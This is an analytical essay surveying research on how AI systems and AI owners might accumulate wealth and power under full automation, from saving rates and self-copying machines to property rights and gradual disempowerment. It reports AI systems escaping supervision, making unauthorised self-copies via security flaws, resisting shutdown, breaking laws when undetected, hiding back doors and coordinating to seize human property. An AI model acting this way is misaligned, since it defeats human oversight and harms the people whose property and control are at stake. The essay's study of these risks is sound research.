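Family fortunes have usually ended when an heir spent them, and in an automated economy an heir who wasted a fortune could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more use of trusts that pay heirs an income but don't let them spend the capital quickly. They think it may be easier for AI systems than for people to bind themselves to a policy. They also expect charitable foundations to own a growing share of wealth. American law requires most foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each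 year, but their assets could still grow quickly if investments returned several times that much.

Starting wealth and attitudes to risk are on Trammell and Patel's list but make no difference to who survives in Blume and Easley's main theorem, because the theorem describes a different economy. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) assume that traders live for ever with fixed impatience, that they can buy insurance against every possible event, and that the economy's total resources never exceed some limit. Everyone has access to the same investments, so starting rich brings no lasting advantage, and nobody has heirs to bind.

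The limit on total resources explains why attitudes to risk drop out. In the standard theory, an owner's wealth grows by

(r − ρ)/γ

a year, where r is the return, ρ is the owner's impatience, and γ measures both dislike of risk and how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Suppose the return is 10%. Humans with ρ = 5% and γ = 1 grow by 5% a year. An AI owner with ρ = 0.5% and γ = 2 grows by only 4.75%, so the humans slowly pull ahead although they are ten times as impatient. When growth stops and the return falls to 0.5%, the AI owner's wealth holds steady whatever γ is, while that of the humans shrinks. Patience wins in the end, but during a long period of growth the advantage can go to whoever is hardest to satisfy.

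Market selection can also fail. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, list the exceptions, which include markets where people can't insure against every risk and economies where consumption grows too quickly. In one example, over-optimistic investors bid asset prices so high that sensible people spend more now and save less, so the optimists end up with all the wealth. This could easily happen in an AI boom, and it would favour whoever was most enthusiastic about AI, whether or not they were human.

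The theorem therefore supports Ramsey's conclusion for an economy that has stopped growing, while Trammell and Patel's list applies to one that is still growing fast. Neither shows how much the winner will already own when growth stops. In the numerical example, that depends on the saving rates and on how soon energy runs short.

### Saving rates against birth rates

Copying an AI system that owns property doesn't copy the property, so AI systems don't get richer than patient human savers just by multiplying faster than people can have children. If an AI system with $1 million makes 999 copies of itself and shares the money equally, there are a thousand owners with $1,000 each. Together they own no more than before, and they have to pay for the extra hardware and electricity.

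Rapid copying is profitable while an AI worker earns more than its upkeep. But anyone with capital can pay for another AI worker, so the profit goes to whoever finances the copies. An AI system without assets could borrow the money, but competition among borrowers would push up interest rates until little profit was left. Rapid copying therefore raises the return on capital for human and AI savers alike, and whose share grows still depends on their saving rates.

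Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to human families. Once most income comes from capital, they argue, a family with many children divides its wealth among more heirs, and the group as a whole gains nothing from having more members. This contradicts the political scientist Eric Kaufmann's 2010 argument that groups with high birth rates would come to dominate the world.

A government might try to protect people from patient savers by sharing out income equally per head, but the fastest-growing group would then take an ever larger share. Today, parents who have more children can give each one less education and a smaller inheritance, which discourages large families. Equal incomes would remove that deterrent. If AI systems also qualified for the payments, they could take over the economy very quickly. Suppose there were 8 billion people and one million AI systems, and the number of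 AI systems doubled every month. After 13 months there would be about 8.2 billion AI systems, and they would receive just over half of all income. They could use the payments to buy hardware for the next round of copies.

Reproduction and patience may be more closely linked than this suggests. Stefanski and Trew (2019) point to evidence that patience runs in families and that patient people tend to have more children. They propose that societies have therefore become more patient over many generations, which would help explain why safe interest rates have fallen for millennia. If they are right, human saving habits can evolve, but only over generations. AI developers could presumably give a new system whatever saving habits they liked within weeks.

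### A race to save

People might also save more if they expect AI to take over their work. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some uncertain date. When that happens, each household receives income from AI workers in proportion to the wealth it has by then, so a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more of this income.

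Each household therefore has a reason to save beyond the ordinary return on investment. But the households are identical and all save more at once, which creates a form of prisoner's dilemma. They consume less in the meantime and end up with the same shares as if none of them had saved extra.

In the model, competition for AI workers greatly raises interest rates and saving. Under two sets of forecasts for when such AI will arrive, one-year interest rates start at about 10% and 16%, compared with 3% without the competition. Households save around 80% of output at first. Without the competition, their saving would be negative for the first 5 to 12 years, because they would expect to be much richer later. These effects don't depend on extreme competition. If the division of AI workers were far more sensitive to wealth, the 10% rate would rise only to 11% and the 16% rate to 18.5%.

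Maresca accepts that saving 80% is unrealistic. The race also depends on the assumption that the number of AI workers is fixed, which seems unlikely to hold. Under that assumption, a household's wealth on the day AI workers arrive permanently determines its share of them. If people could buy more afterwards, they would have much less reason to hurry. The assumption fits land, or shares in a company that never issues new ones, much better than it fits robots.

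Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that humans would keep saving only half their income while AI owners saved 95%. Saving more would help humans stay ahead of AI owners for longer, even though extra saving cancels out among identical households when they all do it. If the humans in the earlier example saved 80%, AI owners would take about 306 years to catch up, three times as long as before.

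### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

So far, everyone has earned the same return, and wealthier owners have gained only by saving more or finding better investments. A large lead would be far more dangerous if size itself made an economy grow faster. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). If an economy can turn output into more AI labour, and that labour produces more output and better technology, its growth might keep accelerating. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

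If growth did accelerate in this way, a country's output could follow the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Take two countries that don't trade or share technology, with outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 0.0005. The larger grows by 3% in the first year and the smaller by 2%. After 30 years their outputs are 600 and 100, and after 33 years they are 6,000 and 118. The larger country's share has risen from 60% to 98%, without any difference in saving and without an attack on anyone. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed at 60%.

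Davidson sees trade as one obstacle to this, because countries that trade freely grow like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. To pull ahead by cutting off trade, a country or group of countries would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks America could reach about 70% if AI raised its position as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's, and notes that America and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but the cost might be small compared with the gains from fast growth a few years later.

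Davidson finds the spread of technology harder to dismiss. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American companies would also earn a great deal by selling AI instructions to German workers building robots in German factories, and those robots would stay in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block those companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort.

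A successful bloc could also be unstable. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer never to form a bloc, unless a government or a binding agreement keeps the winners together.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND's Tobias Sytsma formally models the argument with a leader and a follower. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some leads fade as technology spreads, and others grow until the gap is extreme. A lead can grow even when each part of it would fade by itself. Suppose two equal gaps, one in technology and one in the use of AI, would each close by 10% a year on their own. If each also widens the other by 15% of its own size every year, both grow by 5% a year. If each widens the other by only 5%, both shrink. Sytsma finds that the follower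 can do much more about a growing lead early on, while the gap is small.

A single company faces greater obstacles. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so a company that started with $1 trillion would have to double it nine times to exceed that. Davidson assumes the company might have nine months before competitors caught up with its AI, which would require doubling every month. He thinks machines are unlikely to double that fast immediately after AI can do all human work, and estimates that doubling would take about a year. He later added that a company with much more advanced AI might manage it.

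Even if one company took over the economy, it could still have many owners. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which every investor hands their money to an equally capable AI agent. Whichever agent grows fastest absorbs or merges with the others until one conglomerate is left. Investors whose agents were lucky early on have enormous holdings, but every invested dollar has still earned a return. A commenter objects that people with few shares would be at the mercy of those with many, and would probably lose everything in the long run.

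This kind of takeover would initially favour humans over AI owners, because humans start with most of the world's output. If the two groups traded in the same markets, they would share the benefits of faster growth, and the result would again depend on who saved more. AI owners would have to control more than half of production before they could outgrow humans by separating from them.

### Copying the winner's strategy

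If AI owners gain by saving more and investing better, people could try to do the same. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers whether this works in general. The assumption is that whatever an AI with different goals could do to gain long-run influence, an equally powerful group of humans could do something similar and gain about as much. The name comes from game theory, where the second player in some symmetrical games can't have a winning strategy because the first player could use it instead.

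One objection is that people want to enjoy some of their wealth now. Christiano argues that this gives AI systems only a one-time advantage. Suppose humans with 99 units of wealth set aside 95 to spend as they like and invest the other four the same way AI systems invest their one unit. Humans then keep at least 80% of the invested wealth forever. In the earlier example, they lost nearly everything because they spent 5% of all their wealth each year. How much they spend matters less than whether they permanently rule out spending the rest.

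Wei Dai, a critic in the comments below the post, replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a sophisticated strategy, because humans make mistakes and, he argued, may not understand the plans of a more capable rival. An AI assistant that follows its owner's short-term wishes will also follow the mistaken ones, and will lose to an AI that simply pursues long-term success.

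Christiano answered that the wishes needn't be so narrow. An owner could tell an AI to make money and ensure that the owner stays in control of it, and leave the details to the AI. Dai thought that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses, a narrow one to argue that the AI was safe and a broad one to argue that it could compete. Christiano maintained that he had always meant what people would want after thinking it over. But he conceded that the assumption could also fail if people handed their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

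The sale of the field shows why this disagreement is hard to settle. If a client valued the field at $20,000 and was offered $100,000 for it, an AI adviser that did what the client wanted would accept, but one that wanted the client's family to own land in a thousand years would refuse.

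## Would competition favour machines that make more machines?

A family could keep its field and the machines that farm it, save as much as any AI owner, and face no richer rival, yet still end up with nothing to eat. This could happen if the machines build their own replacements and each generation turns slightly more of the harvest into new machines and slightly less into food.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how this could happen to an entire economy. They assume that humans own everything and that machines only assist them. The competition is between machine designs, and the design that multiplies fastest displaces the others, much as in Korinek's exclusion rule.

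### Machines that copy their own software

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumer good. Firms combine hardware with electricity, and each unit of output can become either a new piece of hardware or a unit of the consumer good. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so the economy has to replace all of it each round. The supply of electricity is fixed.

Each machine's software amounts to a single number, h, which determines how the machine divides its output. The machine first makes h new machines, copies its software onto each, and turns the remaining output into consumer goods. The owner chooses how much electricity to supply and can switch the machine off, but can't change h.

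Suppose that H machines and E units of electricity produce 9HE/(H + E) units of output. With 100 units of electricity, 200 machines produce 600 units of output. Replacing the machines takes 200 of these, leaving 400 for people, the highest consumption this economy can sustain. Each machine produces three units, so the best software has h = 1, with each machine making one replacement and two units for people. With 800 machines, electricity would be so scarce that output would rise only to 800 units, all needed to replace the machines.

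Suppose a copying error changes h on a few machines. The economy is evolutionarily stable if such variants can't spread. Ely and Szentes find that stability depends on how much buyers know about the software.

If the software is transparent, buyers can pay a different price for each design. Suppose a variant makes 1.1 copies of itself, and buyers pay nothing for the copies. In the example, electricity costs four consumer goods per unit, so running the variant on the usual half unit would cost its owner two consumer goods and produce only 1.9 to sell. The owner would leave it switched off, so it would make no copies and its design would die out. But transparency isn't enough. If every machine sold for the price of one consumer good, owners wouldn't care about the extra copies, and the variant would spread. Ely and Szentes prove only that some sets of prices prevent this.

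If the software is opaque, all machines have the same price and receive the same electricity. The variant's population then grows by 10% a generation, while the number of ordinary machines stays level. In the only stable equilibrium, every machine would put all its output into copies. In the example, 800 machines each get an eighth of a unit of electricity and make one copy. No variant can make more copies, because there is no other output left to divert.

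People then consume nothing. They still own all the machines and electricity, but both have a price of zero because they no longer produce anything people can use.

Discarding surplus machines doesn't solve the problem if owners can't tell which ones to discard. The table extends the example to an economy where owners run only as many machines as they can without a loss and discard the rest for free.

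| Copies each machine makes | Machines in use | Copies discarded | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 2.25 | 100 | 125 | 225 |
| 4 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 6.25 | 20 | 105 | 25 |

In every row, a variant that makes slightly more copies than the current design would become more common. Consumption falls towards zero as the number of copies approaches nine, the most one machine could produce with unlimited electricity.

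### Why a small deviation escapes the penalty

Ely and Szentes consider partial knowledge the most realistic case. Before buying a machine, buyers see an imperfect measurement of how many copies its maker produced. The measurement equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so any reading up to 1 + a could have come from an ordinary machine. Suppose buyers destroy all the offspring of any machine with a higher reading, which is the harshest penalty possible. The variant's numbers then multiply in each generation by at least

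h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. Higher h means more copies but a lower chance of escaping notice.

For example, suppose errors never exceed 10%, and their probability falls steadily to zero as their size approaches that limit.

| Extra copies the variant makes | Chance that buyers catch it | Change in its numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
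| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |

Between the last two rows, the copying advantage shrinks tenfold, but the chance of being caught shrinks a hundredfold. A small enough deviation therefore always gains more from extra copies than it loses through the price penalty. Better measurement reduces the size of the deviations that can spread, but some small ones always can. This is why Ely and Szentes conclude that the equilibrium with zero human consumption is the only stable one, however precise the signals are.

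Small advantages also compound. A variant that escaped all penalties and multiplied 1% faster than ordinary machines would increase about 21,000-fold relative to them in 1,000 generations. If it started as one machine in 21,000, it would end up as about half of all machines. A thousand generations would take less than three years if each lasted a day, but a thousand years if each lasted a year.

Precise measurement could greatly slow a variant's spread. The fastest-spreading variant in the example needs about 1,400 generations to increase a thousandfold with errors of up to 10%, but about 138,000 with errors of up to 1%. Ely and Szentes compare equilibria and don't calculate how long an economy would take to move from one to another, so their theorem doesn't show whether the danger is urgent.

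The theorem also relies on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, buyers would catch a variant with a 1% advantage 5% of the time, and its numbers would shrink by about 4% a generation. Imperfect measurement can therefore be enough to stop such a variant from spreading. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability density of the errors has no sudden jumps. That assumption is reasonable for many measurements, but buyers could design a test with a sharp cut-off.

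### How closely this resembles AI in 2026

In 2026, nobody deploys AI systems by letting them copy themselves onto hardware that the systems built. A company normally installs each copy from a master file, so an error in one copy doesn't pass to the next. It can also compare each copy with the master bit by bit. AI systems can copy themselves, though. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite one experiment in which AI systems did so without being explicitly told to, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws.

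The assumption that deviations appear without human choice is much more realistic. Training often produces behaviour that developers neither intended nor expected, and they can't reliably find it by inspecting the model. Ely and Szentes also interpret machines that make machines more loosely, to include AI systems used to train other AI systems.

Suppose an AI system manages a company's purchases and recommends spending 1% more on computing than is best for the owners. An auditor would struggle to show that the company's data centre was 1% too big. If the system also helped to train its successor, the successor might pick up the bias. This example fits the model's logic even though it doesn't involve robots building other robots.

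Owners in the model control only the electricity, whereas today's developers choose the training data, set the tests and decide which AI systems to release. The model's owners also can't redesign their software, even as they run out of food. In the example, consumption falls from 400 to zero and nobody writes a program that makes one replacement and two consumer goods. That is hard to believe if people can still write software or order it from a system they trust.

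The lack of recalls matters less than it might seem, because the proof for noisy signals already lets buyers destroy every machine they catch. But the proof doesn't include tracing that machine's relatives. If buyers combined measurements from 10,000 machines with the same software, random errors would shrink about a hundredfold, and a 1% deviation would be obvious. The developer could then withdraw every copy if it ran the model on its own servers, but not if people had already downloaded it.

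Buyers might still miss gradual change if they compared each machine with the current average, because every generation could be slightly worse than the last and still look normal. Comparing machines with the original design would limit the drift to roughly the size of the measurement error. Under full automation, AI systems might also write the software, run the tests and interpret the results. Human owners would then be much closer to the situation in the model, where they control only the power switch.

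### Does natural selection favour AI over humans?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader argument in 2023 that doesn't require machines to build anything. He starts from three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems already meet all three, since companies develop many different ones, base new versions on old ones or copy rivals' successful designs, and drop those that customers don't want.

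Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones whose behaviour spreads them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. A system that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so a company using the law-breaking system may earn more. Competitors then have to copy it or lose business. A system that is hard to switch off will also tend to stay in use longer. Competition between companies and between armies pushes them to let AI systems make more decisions and to remove slow human checks. So even if some developers built altruistic systems, less altruistic ones could replace them, and quickly if an AI generation took minutes.

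In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet it has produced many gentle, obedient dogs because breeders often kept aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Humans still decide which AI systems to develop and release; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Developers will probably weed out systems that show signs of deceiving people or seeking power.

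They argue that commercial competition doesn't necessarily undermine this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. AI developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems at once, so AI doesn't change only through the small inherited variations typical of biological evolution.

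The reply is persuasive for traits that buyers can see, such as whether planes crash. But a company might never notice that it had bought 1% too much computing. Boudry and Friederich recognise that AI systems are opaque. They compare developers with early plant breeders, who selected plants with a purpose even though they knew nothing about genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. But purposeful selection can still fail. In the noisy case, Ely and Szentes's buyers deliberately penalise machines that make too many copies, and the small deviations spread anyway.

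Domestication doesn't rule out dangerous traits that breeders can see, either. Some breeders wanted vicious fighting dogs, and an army could likewise select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich make this point themselves, and claim only that dangerous traits wouldn't arise by default.

### Where domestication could fail

In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without that control. They report that even very simple digital replicators have evolved cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios. One such ecosystem is Tierra, which researchers kept safely isolated. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes it as a digital soup of programs that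 copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

Müller and his colleagues doubt that animal breeding is a reassuring precedent. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argue that breeders selected livestock and crops for traits that didn't affect human control, such as milk or fur, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so this is weak evidence about systems that can run a business or write software.

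The two sides also disagree about testing. Müller and his colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true but says that breeders also worked this way for millennia, until tools such as gene editing recently let them alter genes directly. That precedent is less reassuring for AI, because one mistake could affect millions of copies at once, far more than the number of people a farmer put at risk by breeding a poisonous potato.

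It isn't always clear whether people still control reproduction. In a research system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, an AI model rewrites it, and the new agent's test scores largely determine whether it has descendants. Boudry calls this breeding because people chose the tests. He also counts it as breeding when people modify models that anyone can download, since dog breeds also came from many breeders with different tastes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system had become capable of evolving.

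Boudry and Friederich agree that their argument fails if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. This could happen by accident, or somebody could deliberately set up a contest for survival among AI systems. After many generations, the winners might resist being switched off much as animals resist being killed. Boudry now thinks it plausible that AI systems will go feral sooner or later.

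The domestication argument could also fail without blind evolution, if AI systems chose the designs of their successors. Boudry and Friederich reply that intelligent systems would then direct their own development, so the process wouldn't be natural selection. But humans would no longer set the selection criteria, so they would lose the protection domestication was supposed to provide.

A reader of Boudry's essay argued that AI had already begun to go feral when OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's investigation, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The incident shows that AI systems can escape supervision while pursuing a task, but not that they are evolving. Evolution would require many generations of copying in which the best copiers left the most descendants.

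Boudry doubts that feral AI would be catastrophic. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Neither comparison is very close. As Boudry and Friederich note, most computer viruses don't mutate, so antivirus companies have mainly been fighting human programmers, not evolution. And a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, whereas AI systems in a fully automated economy wouldn't need humans to survive. Imperfect attempts to eliminate feral systems could also favour those best at evading them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry acknowledges this danger. The well-behaved systems would probably start with far more hardware, which is a better reason to doubt a catastrophe than either analogy.

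### Productive minds without what people value

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how competition could destroy what people value even if nobody lost control of a machine. He imagined uploads, which are software versions of human minds, competing to be productive. An upload might replace parts of its mind with standard modules that did the same work more cheaply, as a company outsources its accounting. If none of the work required conscious experience, the economy could keep growing after no conscious workers were left.

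In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but stop doing the things that make life worth living. Humour, music and play take time and energy. They may have survived in human evolution partly because they helped people advertise their intelligence and health, but uploads might find less demanding ways to prove their abilities. Suppose some uploads spend a tenth of their time on music and others never stop working. If both spend all their earnings on making copies, the constant workers can afford 11% more copies each generation. After 100 generations, their numbers would have grown about 38,000-fold relative to the musicians.

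Domestication might not help here, because employers could be selecting for the harmful trait. An employer who cared only about cheap work would choose the upload that never rested. Musicians with enough property could live without an employer, unless they lost it to owners who saved more. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of mind could multiply would prevent such an outcome.

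## Would human property rights last?

Bostrom's musicians, like everyone who lives on rent or dividends in the more hopeful models, could live on their property only while others respected their right to it. A title to land is useful because courts and police enforce it. Under full automation, AI systems would probably do most of that work too. It is unclear why humans who produce almost nothing would keep property that others could take.

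### Retiring among robots

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares living alongside future robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she hardly cares whether the locals would hire her. She wants low prices, some people she likes, and neighbours law-abiding enough not to take her savings. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots in the same way, and worry less about whether robots share human values. If robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" even though they no longer run the world.

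Hanson later put the comparison to about 70 retired people. According to Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, many of them thought that only empathy stops the rest of us from killing retirees and taking their possessions. Hanson believes there are economic reasons as well. In *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy of uploads, or "ems", he argues that ems might be reluctant to rob humans if both groups depend on the same legal, financial and political systems and still have many social ties.

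But young people have at least two other reasons not to rob the old. They expect to be old eventually, and many love their parents. An AI will never become a human and may feel nothing for any particular person. Like the young, though, AIs would find it hard to organise the theft without damaging a system they also rely on.

Bryan Caplan raised a different problem in an exchange with Hanson published by Econlib (2016). Ems would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance per human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations a year (1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39). Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He also said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that the em era might last only a year or two, and that he didn't know what would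 follow.

Caplan's figure of 0.5% is arbitrary, and the risk might fall as each peaceful generation made the arrangement more familiar. But even at human speed, a 0.5% yearly risk compounds to about 39% over a century. For people to have a 90% chance of keeping their property for a thousand years, the risk would have to average about 0.01% a year, and few legal systems have lasted long enough to show this is possible.

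### The fear of being next

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the fullest economic defence of human property. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. Texans would wonder whether they were next, and people everywhere would work and invest less. He cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. Economic activity collapsed, and within a few years Lenin had retreated from these policies.

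In this view, secure property is an equilibrium among many parties. Each respects the others' property because it expects them to do the same, and because a successful theft would change what everyone expects. The owners don't have to like one another, be equally strong, or need one another's work. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that humans could live entirely on investments and AI systems would still hesitate to rob them, because doing so might damage capital markets in general.

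Whether this fear would be strong enough depends partly on how much humans own. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth and AI owners have the rest. Seizing the human share would make AI owners about 1% richer. If the seizure made investors slightly more cautious, so that growth fell from 10% a year to 9.9%, the AI owners would lose their gain in about 11 years. If humans owned half of all wealth, the seizure would double AI owners' wealth, and the same slowdown would take about 760 years to cancel the gain.

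Humans might therefore be safer from theft once they had become relatively marginalised. The deterrent would also weaken over time, because owners would have less future investment to lose once land and energy ran short and growth slowed.

### Drawing the line around humans

In the calculation, robbing humans makes AI owners more nervous about their own property. It might not if they could agree to deny property rights only to humans. A commenter on Hanson's post about retirees points out that the difference between humans and robots would be unusually clear, which would help robots coordinate. An American might worry if Alaskans were robbed, because he could move to Alaska or have a cousin there. An AI system can't become human, so it has less reason to see the robbery of humans as a warning.

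In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to Trammell and Patel's forecast of a world in which the richest human savers inherit nearly everything. He accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they assume away the main danger by taking human property rights for granted. If AI systems may own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, since the best returns will go to AI systems told to seek them. If humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough, AI systems might coordinate to take it while respecting one another's property. Mowshowitz says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power. Edward I, for example, expelled England's Jews in 1290 and took their houses and the debts owed to them, and English landowners didn't conclude that they would be next.

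Assadi considers three rules that could replace the present one. They would give property rights only to a single dominant AI, only to systems with superhuman powers of coordination, or only to AI systems in general. A lone AI that could overpower everyone would have no partners who might be frightened if it seized human property. Assadi thinks such an AI could arise only if AI software improved itself explosively without new chips or outside data, and he puts the chance of that at 5–10%. This is a personal judgement based on what he calls extremely noisy estimates of how research effort turns into better software.

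Against the other two rules, he argues that even perfectly rational parties fail to make deals when they can't verify each other's strength or can't bind their future selves. AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but any of them could hide a back door in it. He also doubts that the sides would naturally be humans against machines. AI systems will have worked alongside humans in organisations for years, so rival coalitions might each include some of both. For comparison, Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far better organised than the seller.

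A state that Amazon doesn't control protects the ice-cream seller, so his case is weak evidence about a world where AI systems run the state. Assadi's point about mixed coalitions is better, but it requires many kinds of AI with different interests. In Hanson's own scenario, most ems are copies of the best few hundred humans. If most AIs that own property were likewise copies of a few models, each might trust its copies not to turn on it, and a handful of large groups could reach an agreement much more easily than millions of strangers could.

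### Keeping the title and losing the income

A majority can also make property worthless without stealing it. Suppose a field earns its human owner $1,000 a year in rent, and the government introduces a yearly land tax of $1,000 on every such field, whoever owns it. If the government spends the money on power lines for data centres, AI landowners get much of their tax back in a useful form. The human owner still has the field but no income from it. The law doesn't mention humans, so it gives AI owners little reason to fear they will be next. AI systems that could vote, or that advised the people who did, might find many rules of this kind.

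Even if property rights never change, owners can lose some of their share of wealth to whoever runs their property, because they may not know how much it can earn. Before the Industrial Revolution, a landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge the tenant nearly all of the surplus. But a landlord who let land for a factory did not know how much the factory could earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain and built another factory. Human shareholders may know even less about companies that AI systems invent and manage. If those systems work for themselves, they could keep part of each return as pay, hidden profit or shares in new ventures.

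The effect depends on how much of the return on human wealth AI systems keep. Suppose humans own everything at the start and reinvest all their income, while AI systems keep a fixed fraction of that return and reinvest it. The table shows how wealth is divided after the total has doubled ten times. This is a thousandfold increase, about as much as energy use can grow on Earth under the lower of the two earlier estimates.

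| Fraction of human returns that AI systems keep | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Pessimists sometimes argue that if even 1% of the gains from growth leaked away from human owners, the human share of wealth would eventually fall to nothing. That is true if growth never stops, but total wealth would have to double about 139 times before humans lost half their share. A 50% leak would be serious, and some pessimists believe that newcomers already capture more than half of the value in fast-growing industries. Those newcomers are mostly people who founded companies and negotiated for a share. An AI manager that faithfully served its owners would keep nothing, so the size of the leak depends mainly on whether owners can get loyal managers.

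Even in the worst row, humans are marginalised only in relative terms, because they end up 58 times richer. They would then depend on their 6% share staying safe while others own 94% of the economy and manage all of it.

### When states stop needing people

Owners can normally turn to a government for protection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people reasonably well partly because no government can function without them. People pay most of the taxes, and in the United States individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. Governments that needed educated workers built schools, and those that needed willing soldiers extended political rights. Even a dictator has to recruit police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives.

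AI could remove each of these reasons. If AI companies produced most income, a government would get its taxes from them. If machines staffed the army and police, no officer would disobey an order, and a government could use AI surveillance to stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. The competitive pressure to adopt AI that Hendrycks described would be enough to cause all of this, without a plot by machines or anyone else.

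A government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income protects people from falling wages. But citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it, and Kulveit and colleagues think this would give it less reason to listen to them. Their main evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public.

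Norway is a counterexample. It has stayed democratic since companies found oil there in 1969, and most of the oil income has gone to the public. But it was already a democracy then, and its government still needs Norwegian workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Norway suggests that good institutions can survive sudden, easy revenue, but it can't show what would happen if a government didn't need its citizens at all.

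*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people slowly lose influence. Voters who saw their influence slipping might well interrupt that progress while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion before that happens.

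Trammell and Patel argue that political power need not follow economic usefulness. Power can come from being necessary for production, they write, but also from being "sufficient for destruction". AI may enable more people to cause havoc, for example by engineering a virus, and anyone who can do that has to be taken seriously. They hope societies could deliberately spread a milder ability to disrupt, enough to give everyone a say but too little to cripple the world. They compare this to people going to the gym once work stopped keeping them fit.

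People without jobs would still have some leverage, since a crowd can block a road whether or not its members work. But the authorities would have strong reason to take dangerous capabilities away from the public, and AI surveillance would make that easier. Mowshowitz quotes Jan Kulveit's reply that the human share of useful capacity for violence will go to zero along with the human share of capital. Threats that work against people might also fail against machines. An engineered virus, for example, would kill humans but leave data centres running.

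### Weaker owners in the past

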